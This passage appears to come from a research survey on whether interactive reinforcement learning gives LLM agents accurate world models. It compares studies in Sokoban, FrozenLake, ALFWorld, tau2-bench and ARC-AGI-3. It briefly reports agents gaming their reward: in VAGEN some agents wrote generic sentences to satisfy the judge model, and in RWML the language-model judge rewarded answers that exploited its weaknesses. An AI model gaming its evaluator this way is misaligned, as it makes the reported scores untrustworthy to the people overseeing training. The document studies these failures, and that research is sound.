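Shu and colleagues measured only success rates, so "spurious success" is their interpretation of the gap between scores on standard and harder boards. They show a whole-plan agent that simulates a route and gets a box stuck, but that plan failed, so it is not an example of spurious success. Several other explanations could account for some or all of the gap.

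#### Longer plans

Part of the drop may come from the longer plans that harder boards usually need. If the model's accuracy per step stayed the same and its errors were independent, the formula p^H would tell us how much longer the plans must have been. For the whole-plan model to fall from 49.12% to 2.34%, plans on the larger board would have to be

ln(0.0234)/ln(0.4912) ≈ 5.3

times as long as on the standard board. With a third box, they would have to be 8 times as long. But the interactive model took the same tests, and its scores imply plans only about twice as long. Independent errors at a constant rate therefore cannot explain both results. In Maze, the same calculation gives similar ratios for the two models, 4.6 and 5.7, so there is no comparable discrepancy to explain.

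#### Running out of room

Shu and colleagues limited each turn to about 12,000 tokens, including reasoning. A model that needs more fails even if every prediction so far is correct. They say the whole-plan model often lists and checks many possibilities, which could use up the limit quickly on a harder board and could also explain why the score collapsed instead of declining gradually. They do not report how many attempts reached the limit. Repeating the tests with a higher limit would show how much it mattered.

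#### Misreading the board

A model can know the rules and still plan from the wrong starting state. Monti and colleagues tested this by giving GPT-5-mini a correct formal description of Sokoban's rules and a program that could find the plan, so the model only had to describe the corridor. This helped only modestly, mostly because the model still got the corridor's dimensions wrong. A similar problem could affect the 10×10 boards, but it explains less of the drop when a third box is added and the board stays the same size.

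#### Learning less from training

The whole-plan model may have learned less about Sokoban without learning anything false. The starting model solved about 3% of standard boards in one turn, so an initial batch of 256 whole-plan attempts would contain about eight successes. An agent with up to 30 turns can correct harmless mistakes, so it probably succeeds more often and has more successes to learn from.

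A model trained on feedback also encounters more varied positions, including ones that its own mistakes produce. PPO's critic can read the real board after each turn. If a push has made the puzzle unwinnable, the critic can lower its reward estimate, so that training does not penalize later moves for the failure. In whole-plan training, the critic has only the model's own description of the board.

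Researchers could test this explanation by stopping interactive training when the model reaches 49% on standard boards, the whole-plan model's score, and then comparing the two models on harder boards. If the gap disappeared, differences in how much each model had learned would probably explain it. If it remained, the models would have learned different things, though not necessarily false transitions.

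#### Shortcuts

The whole-plan model may have learned shortcuts that suit only 7×7 boards with two boxes, such as moving the boxes in a fixed order. It scored 49% on new standard boards, so it cannot have only memorised the training solutions, but it may still rely on such shortcuts.

#### False predictions

Shu and colleagues' own explanation remains possible, but it would have to account for both harder settings, and a single false belief may not do so. For example, an agent that mispredicts what happens when one box blocks another should have more trouble with three boxes, but not obviously with two boxes on a larger board. An agent that expects a wall wherever a 7×7 board ends should have more trouble on the larger board, but not obviously with three boxes. The agent could have several false beliefs, or one that affects both settings, such as a mistake about where the player stands after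 a push. But that mistake should also make many plans fail on standard boards, where training would discourage it.

### Comparable studies

The online record of Shu and colleagues' paper, last archived in February 2026, showed only the original version of November 28, 2025. There seems to be no published replication, and an exact one would require their private starting model. However, later studies of interactive training test parts of their explanation.

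In the closest study, *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3 models interactively and then varied how many turns the models could take. The table gives Pass@8 (at least one success in eight attempts) for Qwen3-8B on three tasks: FrozenLake, writing programs with feedback from tests (DeepCoder-MT), and querying databases (InterCode-SQL). The models took one action per turn.

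| Task and share of full turn limit | No training | GRPO, full limit | GRPO, varied limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake, 25% | 34.0 | 31.9 | 40.8 |
| FrozenLake, 100% | 58.5 | 78.0 | 79.6 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 25% | 42.8 | 31.5 | 45.5 |
| DeepCoder-MT, 100% | 56.8 | 66.5 | 66.8 |
| InterCode-SQL, 25% | 29.8 | 27.0 | 33.1 |
| InterCode-SQL, 100% | 40.8 | 49.4 | 50.4 |

Ordinary interactive training helped a lot when the model had many turns, but made it worse, sometimes much worse, when it had few. The result depended partly on the algorithm. With PPO, which Shu and colleagues used, training still improved scores on FrozenLake at the tightest turn limit shown here, but not on the other two tasks.

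To find out why, Zhu and colleagues compared the smaller Qwen3-4B before and after training in the same situations. The trained model chose the better next action in only 42.8% of FrozenLake states and 46.8% of DeepCoder-MT states. Those figures rose to 65.7% and 67.3% after the researchers introduced an error, so interactive training had mainly taught the model to recover from mistakes.

This counts against the idea that interactive training automatically produces a better world model, since better predictions should usually lead to better choices from the same state. But it does not contradict Shu and colleagues' scores, because their agents could put several actions into one turn and so practised predicting further ahead. Zhu and colleagues also judged actions rather than predictions, and did not test whole-plan training.

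Their remedy, BudgetMix, resembles WMAct's falling limit. It gives each training task a random turn limit between 10% and 100% of the full limit, and tells the model how many turns remain. Averaged over models, tasks and algorithms, BudgetMix raised scores by 7.5 percentage points at a quarter of the full limit, without lowering average scores at the full limit. So two different ways of restricting turns during training have improved performance when agents get little feedback. Zhu and colleagues also found that single-step quality on DeepCoder-MT declined during ordinary training but stayed stable or improved slightly with BudgetMix.

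In Sokoban, an agent may need to see what its earlier actions did as well as the current state. *Gym-V* (2026) trained some agents on the current state alone and others on the current state plus the last few turns. The agents without this history barely improved, while those with it learned effectively. The paper explains that an agent needs the history to work out which pushes made the puzzle unwinnable. This supports Shu and colleagues' emphasis on learning from consequences, although the history could also help an agent avoid repeating a mistake within the same game.

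Other work examines how often an agent should observe its environment after training. In *PACE*, Li, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to decide whether to carry out one, two, four or eight moves before observing again. Its solve rate in Sokoban was 3.1 percentage points higher than that of the same model with the best fixed number of moves between observations, and it used about a quarter fewer moves. In one example, an agent that committed to four moves at once miscounted its pushes and trapped a box in a corner. The adaptive agent observed again after the risky push and solved the puzzle.

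Shu and colleagues kept the rules of the game the same in all their tests. Changing the rules would be a harder test of what interactive training teaches. *Witness* (2026) trained two Qwen models on 22 games whose rules the agent had to discover by playing, and found gains on games whose rules were absent from training. Whole-plan training would suit such games poorly, because an agent that writes its entire plan before acting cannot discover the rules first.

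A more direct test of Shu and colleagues' explanation is to improve the model's predictions and see whether it plans better. *EnvACE* (2026) trained one model both to act and to predict the environment's responses. This model did better than one trained with standard GRPO and a version with separate models for acting and predicting. The second result suggests that the acting model benefited from what it learned about the environment. Chen and colleagues taught models the environment's transitions before reinforcement learning, and also tested them on harder Sokoban boards and in other games.

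## Teaching agents the transitions of unfamiliar environments

If false predictions make an agent fail, training it on true ones should help. In *Internalizing World Models via Self-Play Finetuning for Agentic RL* (October 2025, revised 2026), Chen and colleagues tested this with small language models in Sokoban, FrozenLake and 4×4 Sudoku. Their agents see the real board after every turn, though one turn can contain several moves.

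### Exploration collapse

Chen and colleagues first trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with ordinary reinforcement learning for 1,000 steps on 6×6 Sokoban boards with one box. The share of puzzles solved in a single attempt (Pass@1) rose from 16.3% to 25.6%, but the share solved at least once in eight attempts (Pass@8) fell from 47.3% to 34.0%. They call this problem exploration collapse.

Before training, the model solved 47.3% of the puzzles at least once in eight attempts. After training, it solved only 34.0%. If Pass@1 is the average over the same eight attempts, the average number of successes on the puzzles it solved at least once rose from about 2.8 (8 × 16.3/47.3) to about six. This is probably because outcome reward strengthens whatever already works on the easier puzzles, and the same weights determine what the model tries on the harder ones.

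The collapse was not universal. This table gives Pass@8 before and after ordinary reinforcement learning for all four models.

| Model | Sokoban, before | Sokoban, after | FrozenLake, before | FrozenLake, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 25.8 | 35.9 | 32.8 | 30.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 47.3 | 34.0 | 49.2 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 35.9 | 35.5 | 26.9 | 16.0 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 33.2 | 39.8 | 41.0 | 24.6 |

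All four models declined in FrozenLake, but in Sokoban only one clearly declined and two improved. In a Sokoban run that Chen and colleagues followed more closely, Pass@k rose for the first 400 steps, even at k = 1,024, and then fell.

### How unfamiliar the states are

Chen and colleagues attribute the collapse to states that the model finds unfamiliar. They measure this with perplexity, which for a text of n tokens is

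exp(−(1/n) · Σᵢ log π(yᵢ | y₁ … yᵢ₋₁)).

A perplexity of 7 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain about each token as if it were choosing among seven equally likely ones. A Sokoban square can hold one of seven symbols, so guessing uniformly among them would give a perplexity of 7. Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 163.9 in Sokoban, 187.1 in FrozenLake, where guessing would give 6, and 15.5 in Sudoku, where guessing would give 5.

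The scores for ALFWorld and WebShop were 6.0 and 11.7, although guessing there would mean choosing from the model's entire vocabulary. Both environments describe their states in ordinary English, which the model knows well from its original training. Pass@1 and Pass@8 rose together in both.

That fits the explanation, but five environments are a small sample, and they differ in other ways. For example, a bad push can make a Sokoban puzzle unsolvable, while an ALFWorld agent that opens the wrong cabinet can open another. Sudoku's 15.5 is also not far above 11.7, so the contrast depends partly on the comparison with guessing. Chen and colleagues treat perplexity only as a rough indicator of how familiar the notation is.

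A better test is to change the notation but keep the game the same. Chen and colleagues added a line to each board giving the coordinates of the player, boxes and goals, which they call state estimation. This cut perplexity to 19.6 in Sokoban and 15.4 in FrozenLake. Reinforcement learning now raised the 1.5B model's Pass@8 in Sokoban from 43.8% to 53.9%, but Pass@8 still fell in FrozenLake, from 51.2% to 34.8%. Unfamiliar notation may therefore explain the collapse in Sokoban, but it can't fully explain the one in FrozenLake, where the ice also makes the result of a move partly random.

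The coordinates helped because they were accurate. With the same wording but random coordinates at every step, both Pass@1 and Pass@8 stayed low throughout training.

### How SPA works

Chen and colleagues' remedy is called SPA, for Self-Experience Agent. It adds a stage before reinforcement learning in which the model learns from its own attempts, with the states corrected:

1. The model plays the game. In each turn it writes a description of the current state, a plan, a prediction of the state after its moves, and the moves.
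2. The researchers replace the description and the prediction with the true states from the environment. They leave the plan and the moves as the model wrote them.
3. They fine-tune the model on 1,280 of these corrected samples, going through them five times. Fine-tuning here means training the model to reproduce the text.
4. They train the model with PPO to complete the task, as before.

Suppose the faulty Sokoban agent makes one move per turn. It chooses Down and predicts that the player will stay at (2,2). Step 2 corrects the position to (3,2), and fine-tuning makes the true prediction more likely. But if the agent makes all five moves in one turn, step 2 corrects only the final position, from (4,1) to (4,2). Any false positions in the written plan remain in the training text.

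The table gives success rates in percent for the 1.5B model.

| Training | Sokoban, Pass@1 | Sokoban, Pass@8 | FrozenLake, Pass@1 | FrozenLake, Pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.3 | 47.3 | 17.2 | 49.2 |
| Reinforcement learning | 25.6 | 34.0 | 22.1 | 30.7 |
| Reinforcement learning with coordinates | 52.7 | 53.9 | 27.6 | 34.8 |
| SPA | 59.8 | 69.5 | 70.9 | 75.0 |

In Sokoban, SPA's Pass@1 is 34 points higher than that of ordinary reinforcement learning. The coordinates account for 27 of those points and learning the transitions for only 7, though learning the transitions adds 16 points to Pass@8. In FrozenLake, the coordinates add 5 or 6 points to Pass@1 and learning the transitions adds 43. SPA also had the best results of any training method on the other three models and in Sudoku. In ALFWorld, which Chen and colleagues tried only with the 0.5B model, Pass@1 rose from 30.4% to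 52.1%.

The benefit appeared only after reinforcement learning. Immediately after fine-tuning, the 1.5B model solved 8.3% of its Sokoban attempts, half its earlier rate. Chen and colleagues therefore describe SPA as a better starting point for reinforcement learning, not as a simulator the agent consults when planning.

### Learning from its own beliefs

One variant of SPA comes close to the process that Shu and colleagues warn about. It skips step 2, so the model learns from its own beliefs about the state, whether or not they are correct. After the same reinforcement learning, Pass@1 in Sokoban was 39.2% and Pass@8 was 44.2%. Both are higher than with ordinary reinforcement learning on the bare board, but lower than with coordinates and no fine-tuning (52.7% and 53.9%), so fine-tuning the model on its own beliefs seems to have made it worse.

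The false states are the most likely cause. Chen and colleagues also blanked out the states and fine-tuned on the remaining text, which did no better than reinforcement learning with coordinates. The plans and moves therefore did not help on their own, while including true states improved performance and including believed states reduced it.

This supports one part of Shu and colleagues' argument, that a model can damage itself by learning from its own errors. It doesn't test premise 5, because the model imitated its own predictions whether or not they had led to a win. The damage also differed from spurious success, because the model did worse at the game it was training on.

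Training on true states was not enough either. Chen and colleagues made another set of transcripts with random moves, replacing every plan with the same sentence, "I will push the box to the target". All the recorded transitions were correct, but Pass@1 after reinforcement learning was only 20.2%, lower than after training on the model's own false beliefs. The model had learned random moves and empty reasoning along with the true transitions. The amount of fine-tuning also mattered. After one pass through SPA's normal data instead of five, the final Pass@1 was 29.2%.

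Chen and colleagues also tried to separate the effects of predicting and planning. Without coordinates, a model fine-tuned on plans and predictions reached 36.3%, and one fine-tuned on predictions alone reached 28.9%. The 25.6% they report for plans alone comes from ordinary reinforcement learning without a fine-tuning stage, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from the predictions and how much from the fine-tuning.

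### Success rises while accuracy levels off

During SPA's reinforcement learning in Sokoban, Chen and colleagues tracked how often the model's predicted next state matched the real one. The match rate was 31.9% just after fine-tuning and 44.4% by step 100. It averaged 46.6% over steps 301–500 and then changed little. Success in training attempts rose from 12.9% to 30.8% over the same period, and by the end of training the model solved 59.8% of its test attempts.

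The early rise counts against premise 5, because rewarding the outcome made accurate predictions more common. But these agents had just learned from true states and saw the real board every turn, so accuracy might not rise in whole-plan training. The later gains in success must have come mainly from something other than more accurate predictions, such as better choices of moves.

A 60% success rate with 47% prediction accuracy does not by itself show that any wins were spurious, because failed attempts may last longer and so contain more predictions. Suppose that 60 of 100 attempts win in two turns with every prediction right, and the other 40 fail after five turns with 15% of their predictions right. Then 150 of the 320 predictions are correct, which is 47%, even though every win had only correct predictions. If instead every attempt contained the same number of predictions, and the 47%,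 which comes from training attempts, also applied to the test boards, then at most 47% of attempts could be free of errors, so at least 13% of attempts would have succeeded despite a false prediction.

The overall accuracy is therefore a very weak indicator of how common spurious success is. A false prediction may also concern a detail that the plan did not need, and the agent sees the true board before its next turn. Counting prediction errors separately for wins and losses would be more informative.

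In *Dyna-Mind*, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2025) found a similar plateau in a larger model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They had a program try several courses of action in the real environment, had a language model combine the results into one piece of reasoning, and fine-tuned the agent on these texts. They then continued training with either GRPO or their own version, Dyna-GRPO, in which the environment sometimes carries out the agent's plan and shows it the real states that follow. The agent rewrites its answer using these states, and training teaches it to produce the improved answer without seeing them. To measure simulation, they had a separate language model score the agent's predicted states against the real ones from 0 to 1.

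| Training | Sokoban, success | Sokoban, simulation score | ALFWorld, success | ALFWorld, simulation score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 71.9% | 0.62 | 78.9% | 0.37 |
| Fine-tuning, then GRPO | 79.1% | 0.62 | 87.0% | 0.38 |
| Fine-tuning, then Dyna-GRPO | 82.5% | 0.67 | 92.5% | 0.43 |

GRPO raised success by 7 or 8 points but barely changed the simulation score. The correlation between simulation score and success fell from 0.78 to 0.65 in Sokoban and from 0.74 to 0.48 in ALFWorld. This drop would be expected if the agent increasingly succeeded despite false predictions, but it could also be a statistical effect, because correlations tend to shrink when nearly all attempts succeed.

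Even so, GRPO also raised success on 8×8 Sokoban boards, which are larger than the 6×6 boards used in training, from 55.5% to 67.8%. An agent can apparently get better at solving larger puzzles without getting better at describing what will happen in them.

### What carries over to other settings

SPA's benefits hardly transferred between games. After training on Sokoban, the agent solved 15.9% of its FrozenLake attempts, slightly fewer than the untrained model's 17.2%, and Pass@8 was 49.2% for both. This isn't surprising, since the two games have different rules.

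A harder version of the same game is more relevant to premise 6. Chen and colleagues moved an SPA agent from 6×6 boards with one box to 10×10 boards with two. It succeeded in 0.9% of its attempts and solved 3.1% of the puzzles when given repeated attempts. A baseline trained directly on the harder boards did worse, at 0.1% and 0.8%. So an agent that had learned from true transitions also failed almost completely on larger boards, much as Shu and colleagues' whole-plan agent did. Failure on larger boards is therefore weak evidence that training reinforced false predictions. But the result doesn't rule out false predictions as a cause, because more than half of the SPA agent's own predictions were still wrong.

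Transfer worked better when the agent could keep learning in the harder setting. Chen and colleagues taught a model the transitions of 4×4 FrozenLake, then trained it with reinforcement learning on 6×6 boards. It learned faster and performed better than models with no transition training, but not as well as a model that had learned the transitions of 6×6 boards. The comparison somewhat favors SPA, because its extra stage provided data that the models without transition training did not get.

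SPA was tested only on models with up to 3 billion parameters, and each figure comes from a single training run. SPA also needs the true state, which a simulator can supply but a website or a company's database usually can't.

### Rewarding correct predictions

An alternative is to make accurate prediction part of the reward. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *VAGEN*, did this with vision-language models, which receive pictures of the environment as well as text. In each turn the agent describes the current state, reasons, predicts the next state and acts. A small judge model, GPT-4.1 nano, compares the description and the prediction with the truth, and the agent receives

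0.5 · m(ŝₜ, sₜ) + 0.5 · m(ŝₜ₊₁, sₜ₊₁)

on top of its reward for completing the task and using the right format. Here ŝₜ is the agent's description of the current state, ŝₜ₊₁ is its prediction, and m is a matching score between 0 and 1.

VAGEN also changes how training assigns credit, first calculating an advantage for each turn and then distributing it over that turn's tokens. A correct prediction in an early turn can thus receive its own credit, whereas with outcome reward alone its credit depends on the outcome of the whole attempt.

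With Qwen2.5-VL-3B, the success rate in Sokoban was 57% when the agent could reason freely, 61% when it had to write descriptions and predictions, and 79% when the prediction reward and turn-by-turn credit were added. Across the same three setups, the average score over five tasks, including navigation and robot arm control, rose from 0.67 to 0.76 to 0.82. GPT-5 scored 0.75 without training on the tasks. The effect of adding the reward and credit varied a lot between models. Sokoban success rose from 63% to 92% with the 7B version of Qwen2.5-VL, but only from 36% to 39% with InternVL3-2B.

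The judge's instructions for Sokoban are loose, requiring only that the directions between player, box and goal be right. When the faulty agent pushes the box on the small board, it predicts the player at (2,2) and the box at (4,2), but the player is actually at (3,2). In both cases, the box is directly below the player and the goal is below and to the right. A description in those terms would earn the full reward, even though the agent wrongly believes that the player stays put.

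Wang and colleagues found that some agents also learned to game the judge by writing generic sentences that satisfied it in many different states. To counter this, they had a language model extract positions from the agent's text so that a program could compare them with the true positions. They also subtracted 0.1 from the reward when the agent repeated one of its most frequent sentences and that sentence was inaccurate.

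Chen and colleagues compared SPA with their own reimplementation of VAGEN, using text boards with coordinates. In Sokoban, the 1.5B model reached a Pass@1 of 59.8% and a Pass@8 of 69.5% with SPA, compared with 44.5% and 50.0% with the reimplementation. They suggest that rewarding predictions during reinforcement learning interferes with learning the task, but acknowledge that their version may not match VAGEN's best performance.

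The full results are more favorable to VAGEN than this one comparison. Across four models in Sokoban and FrozenLake, adding the prediction reward gave a higher Pass@1 than reinforcement learning with coordinates in seven of eight cases. It failed in Sudoku, where every model stayed at or near zero. SPA did better in all twelve cases.

### Learning to predict before learning the task

*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026), from researchers at Columbia University, Microsoft Research and Dartmouth College, separates prediction from the task but still uses reinforcement learning for it. The method, RWML, needs only a record of what the agent observed and did. The model receives the history and an action, reasons about the consequences, and predicts the next observation. It earns a reward of 1 if

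1 − cos(E(ŝₜ₊₁), E(sₜ₊₁)) < τ

and 0 otherwise. E is an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine measures how similar two lists are, and τ is a fixed threshold. A prediction can therefore earn the reward even if its wording differs from the real observation.

Many transitions are too easy to teach the model much, so the researchers filtered them. They trained a second model on a tenth of the data and had it predict each remaining transition ten times. They kept only about one in ten of the transitions that this second model consistently got right.

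The table gives success rates averaged over three runs. The ALFWorld agents are based on Qwen2.5-7B, and the agents for tau2-bench, the customer-service simulation, are based on Qwen3-8B.

| Training | ALFWorld, familiar rooms | ALFWorld, new rooms | tau2-bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16.2 | 6.8 | 31.9 |
| Imitating real next states | 3.1 | 2.1 | 27.9 |
| RWML | 34.4 | 29.2 | 38.8 |
| Task reward only | 82.1 | 79.2 | 38.0 |
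| Imitation, then task reward | 76.2 | 82.3 | 40.3 |
| RWML, then task reward | 86.7 | 90.1 | 43.7 |

On tau2-bench, learning to predict transitions helped about as much as training on the task. In ALFWorld it could not replace task reward, but combining the two worked better than either alone, adding 4.6 points in familiar rooms and 10.9 in new ones. This is some of the best evidence that learning transitions helps agents in unseen layouts. The agents trained only on task reward may just have known less, so the results don't show that they had learned anything false.

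A control experiment makes it unlikely that the improvement came from extra practice with the format. In ALFWorld, averaged over both kinds of room, models scored 13.0% without training, 15.1% when trained on the same data but rewarded only for correct formatting, and 32.6% with RWML. On tau2-bench, RWML also cut the share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that do not exist, from 24.9% to 8.8%.

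Imitating the real next states made agents worse in both environments. The researchers argue that imitation rewards exact wording over meaning and overwrites more of what the model already knows. After training on ALFWorld, the imitation model lost 10.1 points on MMLU-Redux, a test of general knowledge, while the RWML model lost 2.4. Imitation also trained the model to predict without any reasoning, whereas SPA's fine-tuning keeps the predictions alongside a plan and the moves. This difference may explain why SPA's fine-tuning improved results after reinforcement learning, while imitation here left the ALFWorld average almost the same as with task reward alone.

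As with VAGEN, the results depended on the choice of judge. When a large language model replaced the embedding model in scoring predictions, the ALFWorld average fell from 32.6% to 14.5% with yes-or-no verdicts and to 3.6% with partial credit. The judge sometimes rewarded answers that exploited its weaknesses.

RWML also needs a capable model to start with. On tau2-bench it brought large gains for Qwen3-8B and a 30B model, but Qwen2.5-7B struggled to turn what it had learned into better decisions. In Shu and colleagues' experiments, interactive training likewise failed to improve Qwen2.5-7B's ability to plan without feedback.

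### Imitating the form of a prediction

An agent that writes predictions may not be simulating anything. In *Internalizing the Future*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) investigated this in question answering with a search engine and in competition maths. They showed DeepSeek-V3.1 how successful attempts continued and had it write a short passage for individual steps, outlining what would follow and estimating the chance of success. They then fine-tuned Youtu-LLM-2B to write such a passage before it acts.

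The model learned to use the format correctly 99.86% of the time in the search tasks, but it answered only 37.4% of the questions correctly, compared with 38.2% for a model fine-tuned without the passages. Reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers raised these scores to 47.0% and 46.1%, respectively. In maths, both models ended at 28.0%. Llama-3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-7B also showed no clear benefit from the passages in the search tasks.

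Zhang and colleagues call this the format-capability gap. In one example, the model had to find out who threw the overalls in Mistress Murphy's chowder, a line from an old song. It wrote that the search results would provide a direct answer and rated its confidence in its plan at 100%. The passage had the right structure, but it was so generic that it would have fitted almost any question.

The evidence that such predictions are inaccurate is indirect, consisting of task scores and examples like this one. A model could also predict well but fail to use its predictions. Still, the finding is a reason for caution about reading an agent's written predictions as a report of its world model.

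Their remedy was to introduce look-ahead much earlier, in mid-training, a stage between a model's original training and its fine-tuning. They added look-ahead passages to some of the transcripts in a collection of 200 billion tokens. With the same fine-tuning as before, the search score rose from 37.4% to 41.8%. A final stage of reinforcement learning also rewarded the model when keywords from its predicted future turned up in what followed and when its stated confidence was realistic. This brought the scores to 50.6% in search and 29.5% in maths. The keyword reward contributed little, since the search score was still 50.1% without it.

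The reward for realistic confidence is

I − (q − I)²,

where q is the stated chance of success and I is 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if it is not. On average, an agent earns most by stating its true chance of success. But the formula takes no account of why a plan works. If the faulty Sokoban agent were 95% confident in its five-move plan, it would win on the small board and earn 1 − 0.05² = 0.9975, almost the maximum, for a plan in which four of the five predicted positions of the player are wrong.

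## When feedback corrects a false model and when it does not

An agent that enters an unfamiliar environment after training has to learn the environment's transitions while it acts, with its weights fixed. Feedback may not protect it from a false model, although Shu and colleagues' claim suggests that it will, since every observation is a chance to notice a wrong prediction. On the small Sokoban board, the faulty agent could read each new board, repair its plan and still keep its false belief about pushing.

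### Games without instructions

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which develops tests of AI reasoning, released ARC-AGI-3, a set of 135 hand-made games. The player sees a grid of colored cells and can press keys or click, but nobody explains what the actions do or how to win. Each game has several levels, and later levels add rules or combine earlier ones in new ways. The score compares the player's number of actions with a human baseline, so using actions to experiment can lower it.

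The foundation records each attempt along with the model's reasoning. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* (May 2026) reviews 160 of these recordings. The reviewers wrote a correct strategy for each public game, had coding agents compare the models' reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand. GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the standard test, so its examples come from a separate run with a prompt to describe its thinking. The review describes typical failures but does not count them.

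In the most common failure, a model noticed what an action did but did not work out how to use it to reach the goal. In the game cd82, Opus 4.7 had noticed by step 4 that one action rotates a container and by step 6 that another applies paint, but it never combined the two to reproduce the target pattern. Models also mistook new games for familiar ones, including Tetris, Breakout and Sokoban, and wasted actions by following rules that did not apply.

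### A level won on a false theory

The game ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and the player can switch between the characters. Opus 4.7's theory was that a click teleports the active character. It won the first level in 37 actions with this false theory. ARC Prize attributes the win to a coincidence between the misread action and a forgiving level.

The review does not describe each click, but a click that switches control to the other character could easily look like teleportation, because the controlled character is suddenly somewhere else. On a level that only requires a character at each target, both theories might lead to the same clicks.

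The second level required the player to match shapes and push things. Opus 4.7 turned its theory into a new rule, "click each target to fill it", and never recovered. It scored 2.04% on the whole game.

Feedback failed differently on the two levels. On the first, the results did not force the agent to give up its theory. On the second, clicking did not solve the level. This was evidence against the agent's theory, but the agent replaced one false rule with another. The earlier win probably made this worse, since the reviewers found that it made the agent confident in the wrong strategy. This resembles premise 5, except that the reward affected the agent through its record of the game rather than its weights.

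In ar25, Opus 4.7 understood by step 4 that objects move as mirror images, and it won the first level. On the second level it discovered at step 227 that the mirror axis can move, but it then invented rules about punching holes and needing a flip. It scored 0.15%. Failure on a later level therefore does not by itself show that an agent won the earlier level for the wrong reasons.

### How newer models do

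Those models now look weak. The table gives percentage scores from ARC Prize's tests. The later scores are from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (September 2026) and Faisal's *ARC Prize 2026* (December 2026).

| Model | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 0.18 | – |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.43 | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8 | 97.5 |
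| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3 | 100 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2 | – |

GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the median human on 96% of levels. It wrote the rules of each game as compact symbolic notes and used them to track the game's state and to plan. Marcus (2026) welcomes this ability in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* but points out that we don't know how robust it is outside such tests.

The difference between the columns shows how much memory matters. In the standard setup, GPT-6 Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 7.8% in the official test. According to the news site The Decoder, that test discarded the model's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82 when the company kept that reasoning and summarised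 old context. No leading model on the leaderboard had got past the first level.

An agent that keeps no record of why it clicked cannot check whether the click had the expected effect. But memory also lets an agent reuse a plan instead of working it out again, so the gains from memory may not come entirely from correcting false beliefs.

### How often winning agents correct themselves

*How Humans Learn Unfamiliar Worlds* (Liu, Warrier et al., 2026) looks directly for corrections. It compares recordings of people thinking aloud as they played the 25 public ARC-AGI-3 games with published runs by LLM agents. A wrong conclusion counted only if the player had accepted it, not if they were still testing it. A correction had to replace that same belief.

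In 119 successful runs, LLM agents drew 593 wrong conclusions about the rules, about five per run, and later corrected 451 of them (76%). In 144 successful human games, people drew 15 wrong conclusions and corrected 11. The human total probably undercounts their errors because people don't voice every belief, whereas the agents wrote theirs down in reasoning, notes and code.

These agents can correct many false beliefs without a change to their weights. However, a sample of successes overstates how often they do so, because uncorrected errors cause some runs to fail and drop out of the sample. Suppose 100 runs contain one wrong conclusion each, and the agent corrects it in 50 of them. If it wins 90% of the runs with a correction and 30% of those without, it has 45 wins with a correction and 15 without. The agent therefore corrected its error in 75% of the wins, but in only 50% of all runs.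 These numbers are invented, but they are close to those for o4-mini in TurnBench-MS.

The size of this effect in the real sample is hard to estimate. The researchers had 75 runs from Schema and OPINE-World, and only six had failed, so leaving those six out can't have changed much. They had only successful runs from VISTA. All three systems were built to help agents remember and model what they see, so less well-equipped agents may correct fewer errors. But some agents may have dropped a false belief without writing that they had.

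The other 142 wrong conclusions average more than one per run, in runs that completed every level of a game. Some may have played no part in the winning plans, so they don't necessarily make those successes spurious. But they show that an agent can receive feedback after its actions and finish a whole game while apparently still believing something false about the rules.

Liu and colleagues also counted how often agents abandoned a correct rule, as Opus 4.7 seems to have done in ar25. GPT-6 Astra abandoned 55 of the 221 rules it had recognized (25%) in the standard setup, but only 4 of 132 (3%) in the setup that kept its reasoning. Schema and OPINE-World agents abandoned about 4%. This again suggests that memory helps, but the researchers warn against comparing the systems closely. In the setup that kept its reasoning, Astra left visible evidence of recognizing only 41% of the rules, though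 it completed all 25 games.

### What correction requires

These cases suggest three conditions for feedback to correct a false belief:

1. The agent predicts something specific enough to be wrong.
2. The observation can contradict the prediction, because the true rule and the false one lead to different results in that state.
3. The agent compares the two and revises the belief behind the error.

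A participant in Liu and colleagues' study met all three in a game called SC25. The participant guessed that drawing a yellow pattern would teleport the character, then drew it and confirmed the guess. Later the character arrived somewhere unexpected, so the participant reviewed the earlier actions, tried other patterns and proposed that the character's size also mattered.

The faulty Sokoban agent, playing one move at a time, meets the first two conditions because the board after the push differs from its prediction. It fails the third if it simply plans again from the new board. The trained ALFWorld agents that ignored messages about failed actions had the same problem.

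The agent that believes it can pull boxes can fail the second condition, because the four-move solution never tests that belief and only a different action would expose the error. After the first push, the player is at (3,2) and the box is at (4,2). If the agent then goes Up, it expects the box to follow to (3,2), but the box stays where it is. The agent can go back Down and continue, so the test adds two moves.

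Such a test is not always harmless. If the agent instead tested its belief by pushing the box up to (2,2) and trying to pull it out, it would learn the truth but would lose the game. An agent rewarded for using few actions also has a reason not to test a theory that seems to work. Still, about 42% of the successful LLM agents' actions in Liu and colleagues' study served at least partly to gather information, and around half of those tested a specific hypothesis.

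Interactive training gives an agent observations that could contradict its predictions, but the agent can earn the same outcome reward without comparing the two if it reacts well to whatever state it finds.

### World models written as code

Software can automatically check a world model against observations. In *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), an agent writes its theory of a game as a Python program, tests the program against what it has observed, and uses it to plan before acting in the game. With GPT-5.5, the agent fully solved 15 of the 25 public games.

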